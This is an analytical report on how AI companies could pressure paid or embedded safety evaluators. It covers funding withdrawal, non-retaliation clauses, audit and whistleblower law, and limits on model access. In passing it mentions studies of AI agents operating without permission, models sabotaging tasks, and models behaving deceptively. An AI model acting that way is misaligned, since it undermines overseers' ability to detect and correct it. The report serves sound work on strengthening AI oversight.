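Two less troubling explanations are that Standard and Poor's was too strict before 1974, or that paying issuers gave it information that justified better ratings. These possibilities matter for AI, where a closer relationship with a company can also make an evaluation more accurate. But they do not easily explain why ratings rose most where the agency's conflict of interest was greatest. The more convincing explanation is that the agency softened its ratings because issuers were paying it. This result does not depend on any issuer having threatened or dropped the agency.

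### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

In a Canadian medical dispute, the drug company Apotex ended its support for clinical trials soon after a researcher raised a risk. The researcher, Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone in patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. These patients need regular transfusions, which cause iron to build up in the body, and deferiprone is a pill that removes it.

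By early 1996 Olivieri had concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients, who might then accumulate dangerous amounts of iron. Apotex disagreed, but the hospital's research ethics board told her to inform the patients. That May, Apotex ended the Toronto trials and warned her of legal action if she disclosed her concerns. She disclosed them anyway. She later identified a second possible risk, liver damage, and published her findings with colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1998.

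Apotex said that Olivieri had misread the data and that the drug was effective and safe enough to use. It also accused her of departing from the trial protocol. European regulators approved deferiprone in 1999, and the US Food and Drug Administration followed in 2011 for patients whose existing treatment was inadequate. The approvals support the company's view that the drug was useful, but they do not show that Olivieri was wrong to warn patients, because a drug can have serious risks and still be the best choice for someone with no good alternative.

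The inquiries disagreed about Olivieri's conduct. Arnold Naimark, a former university president, reviewed the case for the hospital and reported in 1998. He found weaknesses in the hospital's policies but also criticised Olivieri for failing to report the liver risk promptly to the ethics board. The Canadian Association of University Teachers then commissioned an inquiry by three academics. In *The Olivieri Report* (2001), Thompson, Baird and Downie concluded that Naimark had relied on incorrect testimony, that Olivieri had a duty to inform her patients, and that the hospital and the University of Toronto had failed to support her effectively. During the dispute, the university was discussing a large donation from Apotex.

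The association that commissioned the second inquiry exists to defend academics, so its choice of subject was hardly neutral. But Ontario's regulator of doctors, which had no such role, also cleared Olivieri of misconduct in 2001.

The timing makes it hard to deny a link between Olivieri's finding and the company's withdrawal of support. The motive is harder to establish, since a company that sincerely believes an investigator is wrong may see no reason to keep funding her work. A detailed public record took two inquiries and several years to assemble, and the inquiries began only because Olivieri refused to keep quiet. The case shows that a sponsor can withdraw support after an unwelcome finding, but not how often this happens.

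The Apotex case resembles AI evaluation more closely than auditing does, because Apotex controlled the drug supply as well as the trial funding, much as an AI company controls its unreleased models.

### Why a short list of withdrawals proves little

Few recorded withdrawals could mean that companies do not punish criticism, or that evaluators expect punishment and avoid it by softening their reports. Suppose evaluators find something unwelcome to the company in 20 of 100 evaluations. If no company would retaliate, they report all 20 problems and lose nothing. If every company would retaliate, evaluators who depend heavily on contract renewals might soften 19 of those reports, leaving only one evaluator to publish an unwelcome conclusion and lose its contract. If the company let that contract expire and cited changed priorities, outsiders would count no withdrawals in either case.

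Readers learn of 20 problems in one situation and one in the other. To tell the two situations apart, researchers need an independent estimate of what evaluators should have found. Jiang, Stanford and Xie could use Moody's ratings, and economists studying pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat could repeat the auditors' measurements. AI evaluation has no comparable reference point. Evaluators often test different versions of a model, with different tools and for different lengths of time. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results become more variable as evaluators move from single models to systems of several agents. If two evaluators disagreed, it would be hard to tell whether money was the reason.

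Published criticism is some evidence that pressure doesn't silence every evaluator. METR kept working with both Anthropic and OpenAI after publishing damaging findings about them, but it had no fees to lose. The evidence would be stronger if an evaluator that depends on a company's payments published an equally critical report and the company then renewed its contract on similar terms.

AI companies are also freer to drop an evaluator than listed companies are to drop an auditor. A listed company must have its accounts audited, so if it dismisses its auditor, it has to hire another to examine the same accounts. No law required outside AI evaluations when NPR reported on the field in September 2026, and the European Union's AI Act only recommended them for large developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies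 "have all the bargaining power". The pressure on AI evaluators may therefore be greater than the evidence from auditing suggests.

Publicity discourages AI companies from withdrawing support over unwelcome findings. Most changes of auditor attract little attention, but in 2026 journalists and members of Congress were closely watching how AI companies treated their critics.

The small size of the field will limit what researchers can learn. The auditing studies drew on many companies and on opinions that fit a few standard categories, whereas AI evaluators are few and describe their conclusions in their own words. Poor treatment of an evaluator is also hard to distinguish from the normal rush before a release. Dave Kasten, head of policy at the evaluator Palisade Research, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. An evaluator that gets too little time after a critical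 report may therefore be getting the same treatment as other evaluators.

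## What a ban on withdrawing funding says and how it protects an evaluator

No AI company appears to have publicly promised to keep funding an evaluator whose conclusions it disputes. OpenAI has promised not to tie payment to results, and Anthropic has agreed not to veto METR's findings, but a company can keep both promises and still hire a different evaluator the next year. Evaluators were asking for more than this before the embedding pledges of 2026. At a workshop in October 2024, Deb Raji, a researcher who has audited AI systems, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the barriers auditors face, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024).

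### The AI Evaluator Forum's letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with five conditions for credible embedded evaluation. The Forum, an industry group, published it on 18 September, six days after Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges. Under the fourth condition, companies may not retaliate against evaluators "for choosing reasonable evaluation methods, discovering information, or drawing conclusions that are unflattering". The signatories also want reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and "funding mechanisms that give them confidence they will remain funded even in these cases".

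The funding part of the condition requires a result but leaves the means open. A company could satisfy it by signing a multi-year contract or paying into a fund it does not control, without promising to renew anything. But a promise not to retaliate would not be enough if the company's evaluators did not believe it. This is sensible because an evaluator decides how to word its report before it knows what the company will do.

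More than 100 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. Others run or work for evaluators, such as Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, Rayan Krishnan of Vals AI and Charles Foster of METR. They know the pressures first-hand, though some of their organisations would also benefit from secure funding. Everyone signed in a personal capacity, so the letter does not commit their employers, and it does not bind any AI company.

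### AEF-1 and the evaluators that use it

The Forum also publishes AEF-1, the voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed its shortened test of Astra. It includes a checklist for evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the standard's rule on financial control: the company "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator".

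This wording is in the past tense and describes a completed evaluation. Suppose an evaluator publishes a critical report in March and truthfully states that the company had no control over it. If the company declines to renew the contract in April, the statement is still true. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one company might argue that a threat to stop paying is a form of financial control. That argument is harder to make if the company made no threat and the evaluator merely feared losing the contract. AEF-1 separately requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest. Disclosure can help readers see that an evaluator depends on a company, but it does not protect the evaluator's income.

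The AI Evaluator Forum links to three early adopters of AEF-1, all of them evaluators. METR completed the checklist for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, and Transluce plans to use the standard to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. SecureBio follows the standard and adds practices of its own. It also does not let developers redact its results to hide unfavourable findings.

An evaluator can adopt a rule like SecureBio's on its own, by turning down any contract that would let the company censor it, but a non-retaliation clause needs the company's agreement because only the company can promise to keep paying. If more evaluators adopted AEF-1, that would therefore not show that any company had given up the power to withdraw funding.

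### What OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to

Some of the terms at both companies prevent them from censoring unwelcome conclusions. Apollo Research's agreement lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including evidence, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to the text that thezvi quotes. The limits on Anthropic's right to redact METR's reports give similar protection, but evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers may publish only with the company's consent, Clubic reported. SecureBio is in that tier, so Anthropic could keep an unwelcome finding from the public without changing anyone's funding.

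The public terms contain no comparable protection for funding. Transluce has listed the main conditions of its six-week pilot at OpenAI, and they include no promise against retaliation. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI pays for computing, provides devices and workspace, and decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which may embarrass OpenAI if the company becomes less helpful. However, OpenAI has not committed to the planned second assessment.

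At Anthropic, a ban on withdrawing funding would matter most to Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly. Clubic's account of the arrangement mentions no such ban. A ban would be less necessary if Anthropic strictly applied its own requirement that evaluators not depend on it financially, because they would then have less reason to fear losing a contract.

### Why a ban on contingent fees is not enough

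OpenAI's policy and the first condition of the Forum's letter both ban contingent fees, which are payments that depend on what the evaluator finds. Such a ban covers payment for the current report, while a non-retaliation clause covers later funding.

The renewal-stake calculation makes it possible to compare the two. Suppose a company offers a one-off bonus, B, for a welcome conclusion. By softening its report, the evaluator gains the bonus as well as a better chance of renewal:

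B + d(p1 − p0)V

A ban on contingent fees reduces the bonus, B, to zero. A non-retaliation clause raises p0, the chance of renewal after an unwelcome conclusion. The results below show the evaluator's gain from softening its conclusion, using the earlier invented figures and assuming a bonus of $1 million and a clause that raises p0 from 0.4 to 0.7.

| Rules in force | Gain from softening |
|---|---|
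| Neither | $4.6 million |
| Ban on contingent fees only | $3.6 million |
| Non-retaliation clause only | $2.4 million |
| Both | $1.4 million |

The expected cost of getting caught was $2 million, so in this example honesty pays only if both rules are in force.

An evaluator that doubts the clause will act as though p0 were still 0.4, even if the company intends to honour it. The evaluator's confidence will depend partly on whether it could prove a breach. If a contract forbids an evaluator to reveal its terms, as OpenAI's sample wording does, the clause may still make the evaluator feel safer, but readers cannot take it into account when deciding how far to trust the report.

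### The parts of a non-retaliation clause

An illustrative clause might read:

> The company and its affiliates will not end, reduce or delay payments to the evaluator, or decline to renew its contract, because of the evaluator's methods, findings or conclusions, or because the evaluator published them. This promise covers every renewal decision in the three years after publication. The company may still end the work for a breach of security, failure to deliver, or failure to meet the quality standards in this contract.

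The words "and its affiliates" matter because a company may pay an evaluator through more than one organisation. But the clause may not cover every kind of payment. Clubic reported that Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion over five years in their joint safety work, and they also have a commercial partnership. Anthropic could renew the evaluation contract after a critical report and cut back that partnership instead. To prevent this, the drafters would have to extend the clause to all business between the two firms, or follow the Forum's letter and bar evaluators from having other significant business with the company.

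Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1's rule on financial control covers only the company under evaluation, not its competitors. His example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, which received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. No public evidence shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a clause in a contract with OpenAI could not stop a rival from rewarding harsh findings about OpenAI or withdrawing its money after favourable ones.

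The clause also has to specify which conclusions it protects. A ban on withdrawing funding over "differing conclusions" leaves out findings that the company privately accepts. If an evaluator reports that executives ignored a safety warning, the executives may know this is true and still be furious that it became public. The letter's word "unflattering" covers this case, as does the illustrative clause's mention of publication. The protection should also extend to statements about what the evaluator could not examine, because "The company refused to show us its incident records" may damage a company as much as a bad test result.

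A clause that forbade only early termination would give OpenAI's current assessors very little protection, even if they were taking fees, because a company can wait for a six-week or four-month project to finish. Reductions and delays matter too. A company could technically renew a $2 million contract for $200,000. It could also take five months to approve the next payment and blame its purchasing department, and an evaluator with two months of savings might then have to lay off staff.

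Non-renewal is harder to cover than termination, because a contract for one project normally gives neither side a right to another. The clause would have to create at least a right to fair consideration. For example, the company could promise to renew on similar terms if it still buys that type of evaluation and the evaluator has met the agreed standards. The company could stop buying such evaluations altogether without breaking this promise, either for an innocent reason, such as dropping a product, or to get rid of one critic. But if it did so to get rid of a critic, it would also lose all its other evaluations of that type.

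### How long the protection has to last

A company can also wait for the protection to expire. Suppose renewal is as likely after bad news as after good while the clause lasts, but the company remembers the criticism, and the chance of renewal falls to 0.4 at the first unprotected decision. For an evaluator whose other reports are all welcome, each protected renewal multiplies the stake by d × p1, which is 0.81 in the example.

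With no protection, the stake is about $3.6 million. It falls to $2.9 million with one protected renewal, $2.3 million with two, and $1.9 million with three. Only the last figure is below the $2 million expected cost of getting caught. The stake falls slowly because protection only delays the company's retaliation. It falls at all because the evaluator discounts a loss that is several years away and might have lost the contract for some other reason by then.

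The three-year period depends on the figures used, and different figures would change it. A shorter period could be enough if the company's anger fades or the executives responsible leave. But a clause that expires with the contract would be almost useless for short projects, because the evaluator may not publish until the work is over, so the period should start when the report comes out.

### The freedom to drop a poor evaluator

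Companies can reasonably object that they must be free to drop an evaluator that does bad work. Testing methods are immature, and Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure results reveal much outside the specific settings of a test. A careless evaluator could needlessly delay a useful model, or lead engineers to work on a harmless quirk while a dangerous behaviour went unnoticed. A company that had to keep paying for such work would have less to spend on better evaluators.

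A non-retaliation clause is usually understood to protect disagreement over conclusions, while letting the company act if the evaluator fails to deliver, breaches security or does incompetent work. Failure to deliver is the easiest of these to judge, because a contract can specify deadlines and what the report must contain.

Security rules can also be fairly precise. According to Clubic, METR's team at Anthropic works under binding agreements, and even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see the team's work. If a team member gave those researchers documents, Anthropic could complain regardless of what METR had found. But a company can enforce its rules selectively. If it overlooked three similar breaches and then ended the contract over a fourth, just after a damaging report, the breach would probably not be the only reason.

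An evaluator's competence is much harder to separate from its conclusions. Suppose an evaluator reviews 1,000 conversations and marks 40 as deceptive, a rate of 4%, when the company's safety policy sets a limit of 3%. The company rejects 12 of the 40, which would lower the rate to 2.8%. If a software bug produced those 12 results, the evaluator made a mistake and should correct it. But suppose that in all 12 conversations the model lied while playing a fictional villain at a user's request. Competent researchers could disagree about whether that counts as deception. The company could call either case "poor methodology", although only the bug shows a failure of competence.

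A single mistake would rarely justify ending a contract. The company could ask for a correction first, and drop an evaluator that refused or kept making similar errors.

The Forum's letter deals with this difficulty by protecting only "reasonable" methods, so companies can still reject absurd tests. But the signatories do not specify who decides what is reasonable. If the company decides, the clause offers little protection, because the people who have to deal with bad news will often find the method that produced it unreasonable.

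Agreeing on methods and quality standards before testing begins would help, because the company would have to raise its objections without knowing whether the results would be good or bad. This works well for a fixed set of tests and less well for embedded evaluators, who follow up whatever they find. METR, for example, will set its own priorities within OpenAI's training run and revise its searches and experiments as it goes, so nobody can approve in advance the tests it designs in response to its findings.

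Disputes over such tests need a judge other than the managers whose release is at risk. Transluce's agreement is a possible starting point. Transluce can take disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. The published terms do not give the committee power to make OpenAI continue the work, so a non-retaliation clause would have to add that power.

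A badly designed clause could also reward exaggeration. An evaluator that expects to lose its contract for poor work might publish a harsh report to make the company hesitate to end the contract. In the earlier example, fear of bad publicity might raise the chance of renewal to 0.95 after an unwelcome conclusion, compared with 0.9 after a welcome one. The evaluator's expected income would then be about $360,000 higher if it reported bad news. The company can guard against this by recording its complaints about quality as they arise, before it knows what the report will conclude.

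## How a breach could be detected, proved and penalised

An evaluator that accuses a company of breaching a non-retaliation clause has to prove why the company withdrew its funding. Companies often end contracts for innocent reasons, and few executives will write in an email that they are dropping an evaluator over a report. The evaluator will usually have to rely on circumstantial evidence of the motive.

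In a hypothetical case, an evaluator has a one-year contract with an AI company that expires on 30 June and contains a non-retaliation clause. In March the evaluator reports that a new model poses a high risk of helping attackers break into computer networks, and the company postpones the release by five weeks. In June the company declines to renew the contract, citing cost. The evaluator believes the company is punishing it for the March report.

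### What each side could show in June

| Issue | Evaluator's evidence | Company's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The company acted at the first renewal date after the report | The contract would have expired then whatever the report concluded |
| Budget | Spending on other evaluators stayed level or rose | A budget from January already left out this contract |
| Messages | Managers complained to each other about the March report | Managers compared prices and never mentioned the report |
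| Past treatment | The company renewed at similar prices after favourable reports | The company also dropped evaluators whose reports were favourable |
| Quality | The company praised earlier work and raised no complaint before March | The company complained of errors or missed deadlines before March |
| Replacement | The new evaluator charges as much but uses an easier threshold | The new evaluator runs the same tests for half the price |

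A budget that leaves out the contract is strong evidence for the company if it was drawn up before anyone knew what the evaluator would find, but much weaker evidence if it was drawn up afterwards. The dates of any complaints about the quality of the evaluator's work matter too, because a company can find fault with almost any evaluation.

Most of the useful evidence is in the company's files. The evaluator has its own correspondence, but it cannot see the company's budget drafts, managers' messages or contracts with other evaluators. A clause would therefore be easier to enforce if it also required the company to keep these records and show them to whoever settles the dispute.

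Even complete records may show mixed motives. A finance director working from a list of possible savings might cut the contract purely to save money, but the manager who wrote the list might have put the evaluator at the top because of the March report.

The earlier renewal-stake example shows how much timing alone can prove. The company renewed 90% of contracts after welcome conclusions and 40% after unwelcome ones. Of 100 evaluators that reached unwelcome conclusions, 60 would lose their contracts, but ten would have lost them whatever they concluded. The chance that an evaluator that lost its contract did so because of its conclusion is therefore 50 in 60, or about 83%. If the company instead renewed 85% of contracts after unwelcome conclusions, 15 evaluators would lose them, including the same ten, and the chance would be only a third.

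The June evaluator could be dealing with either company, because in both situations it delivered bad news and then lost its contract. No AI company has a public record of renewals long enough to estimate these rates.

Lawmakers have addressed similar problems with auditors and employees by limiting the acceptable reasons for dismissal, making companies disclose dismissals, and requiring employers to disprove retaliation.

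### Proper grounds in EU audit law

Under Article 38 of the EU's Audit Directive, a company may dismiss its statutory (legally required) auditor only on "proper grounds". A difference of opinion about accounting treatments or audit procedures does not count as proper grounds, and neither, now, does one about sustainability reporting (EUR-Lex, 2026).

This wording covers methods as well as conclusions. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a company from dropping an evaluator over a disagreement about whether a model that lies while playing a villain is being deceptive. It would not protect an evaluator that had leaked secrets or failed to do the work.

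When an auditor leaves during its term, the auditor and the company must both inform the public oversight authority and adequately explain why. The authority can then compare their explanations. The Directive also allows a bad auditor to be removed without leaving the decision to managers. At banks, listed companies and other "public-interest entities", the oversight authority, or shareholders with at least 5% of the votes or capital, can ask a court to dismiss the auditor if there are proper grounds.

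The June evaluator's contract expired, so a rule like Article 38 might not have helped it. The duty to explain covers only departures "during the term of appointment", and a company that lets a contract run out can argue that it has not dismissed anyone. If the contract had run until December, the rule would have helped, because the company would have needed a proper ground for ending it early. A court might then have had to decide whether saving money was a proper ground, which Article 38 does not define.

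The Directive deals with this gap partly by controlling who appoints the auditor. Under Article 37, shareholders normally appoint the auditor at a general meeting, and any alternative system must keep the choice independent of executives. An AI company could similarly take the June decision away from the managers whose release the evaluator had delayed.

### Disclosure in US securities law

US securities rules rely more on publicity. When an auditor resigns, declines to stand for reappointment or is dismissed, a listed company must report the change within four business days under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, a public filing for important events. The company cannot wait until its annual report to disclose the change, according to Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*.

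Under Item 304 of Regulation S-K, a company that changes auditors must disclose whether the auditor resigned or was fired, whether the auditor's reports for the past two financial years contained an adverse or qualified opinion, and whether the board or its audit committee approved the change, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. The company must also describe any serious disagreements with the auditor during those two years. According to staff guidance from the SEC, the US securities regulator, this period also includes the current year up to the auditor's departure, so a company cannot hide a recent disagreement by changing auditors before the year ends. The company must then ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with this account, and file the letter publicly.

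The guide *Item 4.01 Content Requirements of SEC Form 8-K Filings* includes failure to reappoint the auditor among the changes that a company must disclose, so a company cannot avoid disclosure by letting the appointment lapse.

Under an equivalent rule for AI, the June company would have to announce within days that it was not renewing the contract, that the evaluator's last report had found a high risk, and that the two had disagreed about it. The company could still give cost as its reason, and the evaluator could reply that it had offered to lower its price by a fifth. Readers would learn all this without anyone having to prove a motive.

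Regular notices would give researchers the record of renewals that AI evaluation lacks. But they would not establish whether the company had retaliated, or restore the evaluator's lost income. A company might also keep a poor evaluator to avoid suspicion of retaliation. The evaluator would need an exemption from confidentiality terms like those in OpenAI's sample contract, or it could not safely write its reply.

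### The burden of proof in whistleblower law

The evaluator would have a better chance of proving retaliation if the company had to justify its decision. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 works this way for employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud or breaches of securities law.

The leading case involved Trevor Murray, whose work resembled an evaluator's. He researched the market for mortgage-backed securities at the Swiss bank UBS, and securities regulations required him to certify that his reports were independent and reflected his own views. According to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), two leaders of the bank's trading desk pressed him to write reports that better supported their business. He told his supervisor, who advised him not to alienate the desk. The supervisor later recommended removing him, despite having recently given him a strong performance review,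 and UBS fired him.

At trial, Murray had to show that his complaint was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the decision to fire him. UBS then had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired him even without the complaint. The jury decided for Murray, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray must prove "retaliatory intent", which the Supreme Court understood to mean something like hostility.

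The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in 2024 and sent the case back. It held that an employer discriminates if it treats a whistleblower worse because of the complaint, even without hostility. UBS objected that innocent employers would lose such cases. The Court answered that an employer can still win by showing that it would have treated the employee the same way without the complaint. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, added that the employee must still show that the complaint was one of the reasons for the decision, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins reported.

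The statute would not cover the June evaluator, because it is an outside organisation and its warning concerned a dangerous model rather than fraud. But the evaluator and the company could write the same test into their contract. The evaluator might meet its burden with the timing of the decision and one angry message about the March report. The company would then have to show that it would have declined to renew even after a favourable report. A January budget that left out the contract would probably be enough, but a spreadsheet made in April, after the report, would not.

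This test also applies to the finance director's list. If the manager put the evaluator on the list because of the March report, the report contributed to the decision, even if the finance director cared only about cost. The company could still win by showing that it would have had to end the contract anyway to make the savings it needed.

The main disadvantage is that a company with an honest reason for not renewing funding may lose because it kept poor records. That seems acceptable for large AI developers, which have the resources to document a renewal decision. They also control most of the evidence, so it makes sense for them to bear the risk that it is missing.

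### What AI laws and bills require

AI legislation mostly addresses the evaluator's independence at the time of the work. In July 2026, Illinois had the only US AI law that required outside audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) applies this requirement to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. From 1 January 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year. The company and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make any payment depend on the audit's results.

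These rules don't expressly stop a developer from hiring a different auditor the next year. A lawyer could argue that "any payment" includes next year's fee, so a developer that renews only after good results makes that fee conditional on the results. The developer could answer that it has no duty to offer a second contract. The Act also bans retaliation, but only against employees responsible for dealing with the risk of serious incidents. An embedded evaluator may do similar work but has a different employer, so the ban may not cover them.

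The March report might fall outside the Illinois audit anyway, because the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and does not have to judge how dangerous a model is. A developer could give assessors more protection through the safety framework that the Act requires it to publish. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, and the state can fine a developer that fails to follow it. If a developer promised in its framework not to drop an assessor over the assessor's conclusions, the state could probably fine it for breaking that promise. The developer could delete the promise, but it would have to publish a justification within 30 days if the change was material.

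Two California bills from 2025 concern who may assess AI companies. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers' safety practices. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of auditor misconduct. Designation or enrolment might exclude evaluators that lack independence, but neither would by itself require a company to renew an evaluator's contract. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that California's existing law on frontier AI lets certain employees sue over retaliation. An outside evaluator would probably not qualify.

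The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a more ambitious federal bill. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with sponsors from both parties, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Under the bill, large developers would have a year to arrange their first annual audit, with rules on payment and financial interests like those in Illinois.

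The bill would also require the biggest developers to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the government. The requirement would cover companies that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. It would take effect a year after the government licensed the first verifier with room for clients. Verifiers would have to disclose their sources of funding and demonstrate their independence from the AI industry. The government would have to revoke the licence of any verifier that lost that independence.

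A verifier would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. In the June case, officials would have had the March report for about three months when the company declined to renew. They could have ordered another assessment to check its findings, so changing verifiers might not have suppressed them. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would also report every year on threats to verifiers' independence. It might notice that developers were dropping critical evaluators, a pattern no single evaluator could prove. But the bill's provisions on auditors and verifiers do not restrict dismissal or non-renewal.

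In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a legal duty to evaluate them since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which calls for independent external evaluators in many cases. Signatories also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against outside evaluators who test released models and publish their findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. This comes closer to protecting the June evaluator than the American measures do. But legal or technical retaliation suggests lawsuits and blocked accounts, and declining to renew a paid contract is probably neither.

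The European Commission's AI Office is also developing a system to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published a report on the discussion in October. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* states that evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence, though the AI Office describes its views as provisional. The score could warn readers that an evaluator depends heavily on one company. But it would also lower the standing of an evaluator vulnerable to pressure, while the company applying the pressure might suffer no penalty.

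### Remedies and who could enforce them

None of these AI measures gives the June evaluator a clear right to its contract, so it would have to rely on the clause it negotiated. The Illinois Act and New York's RAISE Act, another state law on frontier AI, both bar private lawsuits based on their own provisions. But the Illinois Act's duties add to those under existing law, so an evaluator there could still sue for breach of contract.

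Continued payment would help the evaluator most in the short term. The clause could require the company to keep paying until an arbitrator ruled, which would let the evaluator keep its staff. But if the company had been right about the quality of the work, it would have paid for months of poor work and might never recover the money, because the evaluator would have spent it on salaries.

Damages come later, and their effect on the report depends on how likely the evaluator thinks it is to win. Let r be the chance of winning full compensation, V, for a lost contract whenever the company retaliates. The renewal stake then becomes:

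d(p1 − p0)V(1 − r)

In the earlier example, the stake was $3.6 million without a clause, and the expected cost of getting caught softening a report was $2 million. If the threat of damages does not change the company's behaviour, the evaluator needs about a 44% chance of full compensation before honest reporting is the better financial choice. If damages covered only one year's lost surplus of $1.5 million, the stake would still be about $2.9 million even if the evaluator were certain to win. These figures ignore legal costs, which would raise both.

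A small evaluator would find it hard to sue a large AI company. The lawsuit could occupy the evaluator's managers for years, and other companies might then hesitate to hire the evaluator. Arbitration would be quicker, but if the proceedings were confidential, other evaluators would never learn that the clause had worked.

A public official would not have to worry about future contracts. In Illinois, only the attorney general can seek the Act's civil penalties, which are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, the largest first fine would be less than a day's revenue. DLA Piper says that no state body has an explicit right to see unredacted audit reports, which could make it harder for the attorney general to understand what the company and auditor disagreed about.

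Public notice would be the simplest duty to enforce, because a regulator would only have to show that the company had missed a deadline or left out a required fact. Until a law required such notices, companies could promise them in contracts and allow evaluators to publish their own account if the company failed to give notice. A notice would warn other evaluators if a company had no convincing explanation for withdrawing funding, and would do little harm to a company that had one.

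Refusing to recognise the replacement evaluator's report could remove much of the benefit of retaliation. If the June company needed an outside assessment before it could sell its model to a government, it would gain little from hiring a more lenient evaluator whose report the government wouldn't accept. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could enforce such a rule. Its standards would need government approval, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

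That body would have to be careful about whom it punished, because the new evaluator might be competent and unaware of the dispute. It could suspend recognition until the new evaluator had read the March report and explained in writing why its own conclusion differed.

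## Pressure that a funding ban does not reach

Companies can influence even an evaluator they do not pay. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR took no fee, but it wrote that it relies on strong working relationships with companies and that this affected the study. It let any company drop out silently partway through, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that mattered little to its main assessment and that it could not solidly defend. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

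METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good practice. But comparisons between the companies might have helped a regulator or customer see which one was taking more care. The companies could redact their own non-public information but had no right to approve the report as a whole, so METR made some of these concessions on its own, and a ban on withdrawing funding would not have prevented them.

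### Why access works like a fee

Evaluators need access to test unreleased models, and some also use AI models as research tools. Companies give METR tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns that employees of AI companies may increasingly have better models than outside safety researchers do. If so, an evaluator that lost access would also do its other research more slowly than the company it was trying to check.

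The renewal-stake formula also applies to access if V is the value an evaluator places on keeping that access, rather than the value of future fees. Suppose an evaluator would give up $2 million in donations to keep its access to one company's models. It expects a 90% chance of keeping that access after a welcome conclusion and a 60% chance after an unwelcome one. With the same discount factor of 0.9 as before, the stake is 0.9 × 0.3 × $2 million, or $540,000, and a clause that protects only funding does not reduce it.

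This calculation counts only the evaluator's own loss, but evaluators may also worry about access for the whole field. METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it, Reuters reported. They said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls.

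### Less access, less time and fewer credits

A company can also prevent an unwelcome conclusion by limiting evaluators' access to its model, because an evaluator with less access is more likely to miss a dangerous ability. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the internals fully and train the model further.

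Computing credits matter because rare behaviour takes many attempts to find. Suppose a model sabotages 1% of tasks of a certain kind. An evaluator with enough credits for 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of seeing sabotage. With credits for 30 attempts, the chance falls to about 26%. A company that cut the credits would probably receive a more reassuring report, even from an honest evaluator.

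Time limits have a similar effect. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and argue that longer periods let evaluators design special tests, rerun them and fix errors. Late access to information can also distort a result. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after pointing out gaps in the data, so a two-day investigation would probably have ended without those transcripts. They praised the access they eventually got, and there is no evidence that the delay was deliberate.

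The simplest way for a company to punish an unpaid evaluator is not to invite it to test the next model. The company does not have to cancel anything, and it may have good reasons for leaving the evaluator out. Giving access takes employees' time and creates security risks, and the next model may require different expertise.

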